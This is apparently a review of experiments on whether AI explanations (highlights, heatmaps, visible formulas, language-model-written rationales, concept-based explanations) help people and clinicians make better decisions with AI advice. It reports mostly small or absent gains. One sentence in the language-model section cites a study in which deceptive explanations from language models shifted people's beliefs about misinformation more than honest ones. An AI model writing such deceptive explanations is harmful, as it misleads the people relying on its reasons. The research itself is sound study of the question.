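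Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

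The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation with a percentage showing how confident it was. This is a demanding comparison, because a confidence figure is cheap to provide and already gives people some idea of when to doubt the AI. Other groups also saw one of these explanations:

- The argument for the AI's answer. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had counted most towards it.
- The arguments for the AI's two likeliest answers.
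- An adaptive version, which added the argument for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

No software could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote them using a test preparation book. They also wrote explanations for the reviews, to check whether better explanations would help more.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone was right 84% of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89% of the time. People and AI together achieved this complementary performance on all three tasks, with or without explanations. But no explanation, including those the researchers wrote themselves, improved accuracy significantly over the confidence figure. Even so, 70% of people who saw the adaptive version of the researchers' explanations for the beer reviews rated the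 AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. This may be because most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews people found easy, so they noticed the mistakes and relied on the AI less.

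This is only partly consistent with Turek's report that explanations in the DARPA programme helped more when the AI was wrong. The experiment also provides less evidence about wrong advice than its size suggests, because the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions.

As intended, the adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But their accuracy did not improve significantly, because someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. This is especially hard on the LSAT, where rejecting one answer leaves three others.

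### Seeing the model itself

Highlights from LIME may be unfaithful to the model, which could explain why they help so little. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. One version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight facts about the apartment. Some people saw the formula with its numbers, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from the display.

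The first experiment tested 1,250 people on ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice this error.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's error less than people who had a black box. On the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model estimated the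 price best, and people who could see the formula did worst.

The second experiment moved the prices closer to the US average, in case people had been thrown by New York's, and gave much the same results with 750 new participants. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. This let the researchers measure how far the model moved them, using a quantity called weight of advice:

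$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the two-fact formula and the eight-fact black box. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the errors about as well as everyone else.

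In the fourth experiment, 800 people again saw the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Half of them also saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model's error less than people who had a black box, but the difference was not significant among those who got the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

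The harm from transparency appeared in three of the four experiments and disappeared when people were prompted to think about the apartment. None of the experiments showed the benefit the researchers had expected, that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely when it was right. The experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with people who had no training in valuing property.

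The formula did help the researchers design the apartment with three bathrooms. They read it to see where it would go wrong, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same display can therefore help someone look for faults in a model without helping someone else use the model to price an apartment.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than weights or highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Martens and others had a language model turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in at least 90% of cases. The stories also tended to give them a much better understanding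 of the model than SHAP values alone, but this did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions. Marusich and colleagues also cite experiments in which Danry and others (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Marusich and colleagues tested whether such explanations lead to more accurate decisions. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict whether people had high incomes and whether students would pass a course, and to explain each prediction in three styles: neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation in one of these styles, and each made 20 decisions. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

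Accuracy did not change significantly with any style of explanation, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive style did not increase this effect further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. It also made them slower to decide.

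People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. That would explain why following the AI more did not make them more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall accuracy result. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect very different results from the newer ones, but they have not tested the newer models' explanations on people.

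Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a newer model and separated right from wrong advice more carefully. They asked 240 people, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the prices in German car listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, using only the photographs, only the written specifications, and then both together, which produced the advice. Some people also saw the two partial assessments, and some saw written explanations. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers picked listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

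| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and partial assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, partial assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

With the groups combined, explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which narrowly passed the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.025). The gain came from people following correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, the results provide no evidence that explanations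 helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. People in every group would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had followed all the advice.

The partial assessments show that an extra detail can make people follow advice more often without helping them judge whether it is right. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether the photographs and specifications pointed to the same answer or to different ones. Agreement between the two was therefore no evidence that the advice was right. Yet when people could see that the two agreed, they followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Seeing that the two disagreed made almost no difference.

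Neither of these 2026 experiments included people who decided without advice, so they can show how adding explanations to the advice affected decisions, but not whether the advice itself improved decisions.

### What the combined studies show

A single experiment can easily miss a small effect. Researchers therefore combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. To put different tasks on one scale, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by how much individuals' scores typically vary (the standard deviation):

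$$\text{effect size}\approx\frac{\text{average of group A}-\text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In the car experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.1 would be a difference of a little over one point.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

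*AutoAnalysis* (2026) follows up this work by using AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the average. Its estimate in October 2026 was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The complementary performance that Bansal and colleagues observed is therefore not the usual result. But these averages measure the effect of working with an AI in general, and explanations can help a little even when a person does worse than the AI alone.

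In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues made the first attempt to isolate the effect of explanations. They had only nine papers, and found that explained advice had a small advantage over unexplained advice that was not statistically significant. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) reached a similar result with 14 papers.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the fullest analysis so far, covering 33 studies from 27 papers. All measured how often people made the right choice between two options. Haag left out studies that asked people to guess the AI's output. Haag also left out studies in which the same people worked with and without explanations, because the participants might have improved through practice.

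| Comparison | Participants | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Explained against unexplained, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | fewer than 7,706 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |

If individuals' scores varied as much as in the car experiment, advice with an explanation would raise accuracy by about six percentage points over no advice, and about one of those points would come from the explanation. A single experiment would need almost 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 in each group, so their result does not rule out such an effect.

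The true benefit may be even smaller than one point. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its methods had distorted its result. Typical problems were that researchers had not explained how they assigned people to groups, had excluded many participants afterwards, or might have reported their results selectively. Compared with unexplained advice, the average effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk (0.11 to 0.45), 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. This suggests that weak methods account for part of the apparent benefit. Haag found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

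The kind of explanation did not seem to matter much either. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance alone could easily produce differences this large. The studies tested only whether people classified cases correctly, so counterfactuals may still be the best explanation for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

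Results also varied between studies, mostly because of a few unusual ones. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, the average stayed almost the same, at 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), and the remaining studies largely agreed. A small effect therefore seems to be typical of these tasks, rather than the average of large benefits and large harms. Some of the comparison groups also saw the AI's confidence, which may have reduced the added benefit of explanations.

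Haag's analysis pools results on overall accuracy, without separating cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised accuracy by almost three points, but people caught no more of the AI's mistakes. A result like this would count as a success in Haag's average.

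## Do explanations change clinicians' decisions for the better?

People recruited online often know little about the task, so they may not recognise a bad explanation. A doctor should recognise one more easily. If a heatmap for a pneumonia prediction marks the patient's collarbones, a doctor has good reason to doubt the model, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes (short descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition)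 was the cause.

The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of these diagnoses were correct. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an AI model's predictions for six more patients, and the rest to see predictions with heatmaps over the X-ray. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

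| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by about two percentage points less when they saw heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse. Without heatmaps, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary prediction raised it.

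One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. On the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia, its heatmap marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmap seems to have been faithful, since it showed, about as clearly as a heatmap can, that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

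Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. They have to notice that the bright patches lie outside the lungs, realise that this makes the prediction unreliable, and then diagnose the patient without it. A heatmap also shows which regions the model used but not which features it used within them, and nothing on the X-ray linked the bright patches to age. The graduate students who learned to distrust a wolf classifier because it relied on snow in the pictures had all taken a machine learning course. Clinicians may not know that models take such shortcuts, although the FDA's guidance relies on them to review the basis for a recommendation.

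### Choosing a dose

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but many treatment decisions have no agreed answer. For example, sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat this with fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but disagree widely about how much of each to give.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to set both doses for 16 patients each. The doctors had no aid for some patients. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with a feature attribution listing the facts about the patient that had mattered most to the recommendation.

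Since nobody knew the best dose, the researchers measured how far each kind of aid moved prescriptions away from what unaided doctors chose. The AI's advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. It moved the vasopressor dose by the same amount with or without an explanation. Colleagues' prescriptions had no statistically significant effect. Doctors were therefore willing to follow the AI, but explanations did not make them more willing.

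That result is hard to call good or bad. If the explanations had led doctors to follow sensible advice more and poor advice less, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the experiment could not have detected either. The experiment does show that doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it influences them. They rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings followed the explained advice no more closely than those who gave lower ones.

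Several doctors commented that the facts the AI relied on did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. A model can be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors do not see in their own practice. But a doctor who judges explanations by medical plausibility will probably reject one based on such a pattern, even if the explanation is faithful and the advice is good.

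The same group then tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. They chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation on a screen, and could then revise their choices. Four explanations appeared beside the recommendation, including examples from the training data and a list of the most important inputs.

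Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Doctors looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. That gap could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Still, doctors who had already chosen a dose may have compared it with the AI's and seen that the AI's was absurd, without needing to know how the AI had arrived at it.

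*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar simulation with much the same result. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they still let some unsafe ones through, and they gave the explanations no more attention when the advice was unsafe. A colleague at the bedside could persuade a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation.

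### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Heatmaps leave doctors to work out what the model found in the region it marked. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that names what it found. The system looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation lists the features and outlines each one on the photograph. The explanation is therefore concept-based, although the outlines come from Grad-CAM.

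In one study, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases: alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles, rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It reached 73.2% with explanations, but this second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Accuracy improved for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30.

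Explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%, both highly significant increases, but did not make their diagnoses detectably better. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations, 79.5% of the time instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, but an effective safeguard would have lowered agreement in these cases.

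The explanations may not account for all of the extra confidence, because the phase with explanations always came last and was the only one that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with those they had given earlier for the same image, which suggests that their trust depended partly on how plausible the reasons seemed.

The effect of explanations also depended on experience. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) gained more from explanations than from the AI's diagnosis alone. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when it came with an explanation. Explanations that use specialist vocabulary may mainly help specialists.

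*Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) used the same three steps to study brain tumour diagnosis. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans and judged how aggressive the tumour was. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Again, only the first improvement was statistically significant. The AI alone was right 88.0% of the time, so even with explanations the neurosurgeons only about matched it.

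Jin and Fatehi had compared 16 explanation methods and picked SmoothGrad for how truthfully it described the model, so an unfaithful heatmap probably doesn't explain this result. The neurosurgeons did change some decisions because of the explanations, but 31% of those changes were for the worse.

Explaining sound AI advice added 1.5 percentage points of accuracy in respiratory failure, 0.9 in melanoma and 0.8 in brain tumours. Haag's analysis implies a similar gain of about one point for ordinary users. Medical training therefore does not seem to make explanations much more useful, at least when the AI is working normally.

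### What 51 imaging studies found

The wider literature looks more favourable at first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
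|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first, second and fourth rows consist mostly of opinions. People can be wrong even about their own understanding. One of the better studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated how well they understood it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is typical of research on whether doctors accept AI. Ten radiologists said that each of three kinds of explanation would make them more willing to adopt a system for staging lung cancer, but the main results are ratings, which do not show whether the radiologists staged cancers more accurately.

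In the row on diagnostic decisions, some comparisons are against unexplained advice and others are against no advice. For example, Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' gain among the positive results, although most of it came from the AI's prediction rather than the saliency map.

About two thirds of the studies also had ten or fewer participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. One favourable mammography study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, recruited four radiologists from a single institute. In a study this small, one unusually attentive participant can change the result.

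*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria than the imaging review, including only studies with at least 30 clinicians. It covered written cases and heart recordings as well as images. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The share of positive results was 38%, compared with 68% in the imaging review. We would expect such a gap if small studies and loose comparisons had inflated the imaging review's figure.

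Only six of the 51 imaging studies set out to measure safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment designed around such cases, which they treat separately because a person had made its explanations. In that experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists scored each breast in 15 mammograms for signs of cancer. The supposed AI suggested a score for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

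Radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Some saw no explanation, some could open a heatmap, and some could also open a chart of case attributes such as the shape and density of the suspicious area. Errors did not differ significantly between these groups. Showing some of the radiologists a video about the pitfalls of AI did not help either.

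The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where one was available, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the chart would have helped someone who studied it.

The researchers divided the 92 radiologists into seven groups, but only three differed in the explanations they received, so the test of explanations was smaller than the total suggests. The other four groups had every explanation and differed only in the video they watched. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look suspicious, so they may have seemed sensible even beside a wrong score. A heatmap from a real model might reveal the mistake more often. In Jabbour's experiment, however, real heatmaps did reveal the model's mistakes, and clinicians'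 accuracy still did not recover.

More detailed explanations can even make clinicians less accurate. In a study by Rezaeian and colleagues that the reviewers rated as low risk, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score up to a map of the tumour. They were most accurate with the simplest version. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of AI output did not significantly affect how radiologists assessed nodules on lung scans, although their confidence mostly rose after they saw the AI's recommendation.

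### Heatmaps, similar cases and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion about other kinds of explanation. Of the 51 studies, 37 tested feature attributions, mostly heatmaps. The better of these studies generally found that heatmaps improved doctors' opinions of the AI but not their diagnoses. Results were more consistently positive in the eleven studies that tested example-based explanations and the six that tested concept-based ones.

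Examples might work better than highlighted regions because a doctor can glance at a highlighted region and move on, but has to compare a similar case with the patient to get anything from it. That comparison might reveal that the AI is wrong. Concepts have another advantage over highlighted regions because they give the doctor a specific claim to check against the image, such as "irregular border".

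However, the evidence for both is thin because the studies had few participants. The reviewers' case rests mainly on the studies in the table, excluding the last row.

| Kind of explanation | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 118 non-experts | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction than with heatmaps |
| Similar past cases | 16 clinicians | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
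| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 10 clinicians | Better accuracy and better-judged trust |
| Anatomical landmarks in fetal ultrasound | 46 clinicians | Rated useful in about three quarters of cases |
| Concepts in prostate MRI | 7 radiologists | More accurate scoring |
| Concepts in digestive disease | 5 specialists | Preferred to heatmaps |
| Named features of melanoma | 116 clinicians | No significant gain in accuracy |

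The reviewers call the study of counterfactual images their strongest evidence for example-based methods. Its software altered a medical image just enough to change the model's prediction, so people could compare the two versions. The design was good because the researchers assigned participants to explanations at random and calculated the sample size they needed in advance. But the participants were not clinicians, and the reported advantages were in how well people felt they understood the system and how much they trusted it. Doctors may not share these preferences. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people standing in for patients were more satisfied with counterfactuals than physicians were.

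The two studies that found a safety benefit had 16 and 10 clinicians. Both came from a group led by Federico Cabitza, which had designed the explanations to slow doctors down. In one, doctors saw similar cases instead of a heatmap, and in the other they saw the evidence on both sides. Both designs are promising, and other researchers should test them with more people. The same group also reported that coloured saliency maps did not help 16 readers of orthopaedic images.

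Examples and concepts do not always protect against mistakes. In another small study, prototypes and scores for named attributes made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, nine radiologists judged scans first without the AI, then with both the model's estimate of cancer risk and the matching prototypes. Any improvement could come from the estimate alone, so this comparison cannot show what the prototypes contribute.

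The closest to a fair comparison between heatmaps and concept-based explanations comes from studies of prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that heatmaps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven other radiologists did better with interactive concept-based explanations. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

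The study in the last row of the table, which the review does not include, is the largest test of concept-based explanations on clinicians. Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists explanations that used dermatologists' own terms and showed where each feature was, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The study did not test heatmaps, so concepts may still be better than heatmaps. But the pooled results for ordinary users showed no reliable difference between kinds of explanation, and a few studies with fewer than 20 clinicians are not enough to show that medicine is an exception.

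### When the explanation is wrong

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) deliberately created cases where an AI's advice was sound but its explanation was nonsense. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both the recommended dose and an explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

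The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units of insulin when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The total improvement was significant, but the part due to the explanation was not. Their confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the four junior clinicians, whereas with melanoma, experienced people benefited most from explanations. Both patterns are uncertain because the groups were so small.

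For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that each input was shown with another input's contribution. Specialists checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit of AI assistance, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, especially for the junior clinicians.

So the clinicians did react to what the explanations contained, and a nonsensical reason for a dose gives a doctor some cause to distrust it. But in this case the dose still came from the ordinary model, so distrusting it could make their decisions less accurate. A hospital that adds unreliable explanations to a reliable model could make its doctors' decisions worse.

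The ordinary explanations in this study also have a problem, because the developers made them agree with medical knowledge without changing the model that calculated the doses. The explanations began as Shapley values extended to cover pairs of inputs. After specialists reviewed them, the developers added constraints, and the share of items that specialists considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

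In one case, a patient had received less insulin before lunch the previous day, and their blood sugar had risen after lunch. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The constrained version showed it raising the dose. If the model was lowering the dose for that reason, the original explanation was a valuable warning, and the constrained version hid it. The developers' change made the explanations more plausible, but it may also have made them less faithful to the model, and the clinicians' growing confidence is not evidence either way.

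### Explanations from chatbots

Doctors can ask a chatbot for its reasons in ordinary language. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a medical chatbot should present those reasons. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 patients with lung lesions that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. A prototype chatbot suggested a diagnosis and explained it with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The chatbot made more mistakes in half of the sessions than in the other half.

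The format of the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but it affected how long the doctors took, how hard they found the work and how much they trusted the system. Decision trees required the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest. Doctors trusted and liked highlighted text the most, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it least.

The experiment could easily have missed a difference in accuracy between the formats. Doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable chatbot and 95.5% with the less reliable one, which left little room for any format to help. All four formats also included an explanation, so the results do not show whether an explanation is better than none.

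Physicians can gain little from access to a real language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently didn't use much of what it could have told them, so in this trial an explanation that persuaded them to follow it more often might have raised their scores.

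Persuasion would do harm whenever the model was wrong. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. This result is discouraging for rules, such as the EU's, that rely on training to help people oversee AI. Neither trial compared a language model's answers with and without its explanations, so neither shows what the explanations added.

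### What vignettes cannot show about patients

None of the 51 imaging studies measured how explanations affected patients. On a ward, a doctor may correct a wrong diagnosis the next morning when the patient fails to respond to treatment, which can't happen in a vignette. A right diagnosis may make no difference if the treatment would have been the same anyway. An improvement of one percentage point in a reader study could therefore mean many fewer deaths or no change in deaths.

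The mix of cases is also artificial, because researchers need many errors in order to study them. In the mammography experiment, more than a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in Jabbour's experiment, half of the predictions came from a biased model. In a hospital where the AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, bad advice would do less damage overall, but doctors might also stop looking for errors.

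In practice, doctors can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, which might help them catch mistakes they would miss on a screen. They are also busier and more tired, and may never open the explanation. In one emergency department deployment included in the imaging review, doctors saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps and changed none of their diagnoses.

A vignette study also lasts an hour or two. Ud Din and colleagues found no research on whether, over months, clinicians learn when to trust a system, stop reading its explanations, or lose skills they no longer practise.

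Measuring the effect on patients is possible but takes very large trials. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per thousand women came to light in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. Even with that many women, the difference could be due to chance. The trial tested AI support as a whole and did not measure deaths. Explanations have so far added much less to doctors' accuracy than the AI's advice has, so a trial of their separate effect on patients would probably need to be even larger.

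## What happens when people use explanations in their real work?

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, UC San Diego Health added an AI tool to two busy emergency departments. About four minutes after a chest X-ray, doctors could open a second copy of the image with a coloured heatmap showing how likely each point was to be consolidation, which is fluid-filled lung tissue and a sign of pneumonia. The doctors used the tool on their usual screens while treating real patients.

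In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) asked the 45 physicians in this deployment three short questions about 202 X-rays. They did not compare diagnoses with and without the tool. Ud Din and colleagues, who reviewed 51 imaging studies, write that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, but the original paper doesn't show that.

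In 41 of the 202 responses, physicians reported that the heatmap had contributed to a decision. They mentioned the treatment plan in 12 of these responses, further tests in 11, how long the patient stayed in the department in 11 and the final diagnosis in 6. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the heatmap, and that some of these patients tested positive and went into quarantine when they might otherwise have been missed.

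These are doctors' own reports, and doctors who disliked the tool or were too busy could decline to answer. The reports suggest that the heatmap sometimes influenced care, but they don't show whether it improved care. Carlile and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating and planned a follow-up randomised trial.

The study also can't show what an explanation adds to a prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe the heatmaps as Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, but the hospital's network was built to estimate a probability for every pixel, so the heatmap was the prediction itself. No group of doctors saw a prediction without a heatmap.

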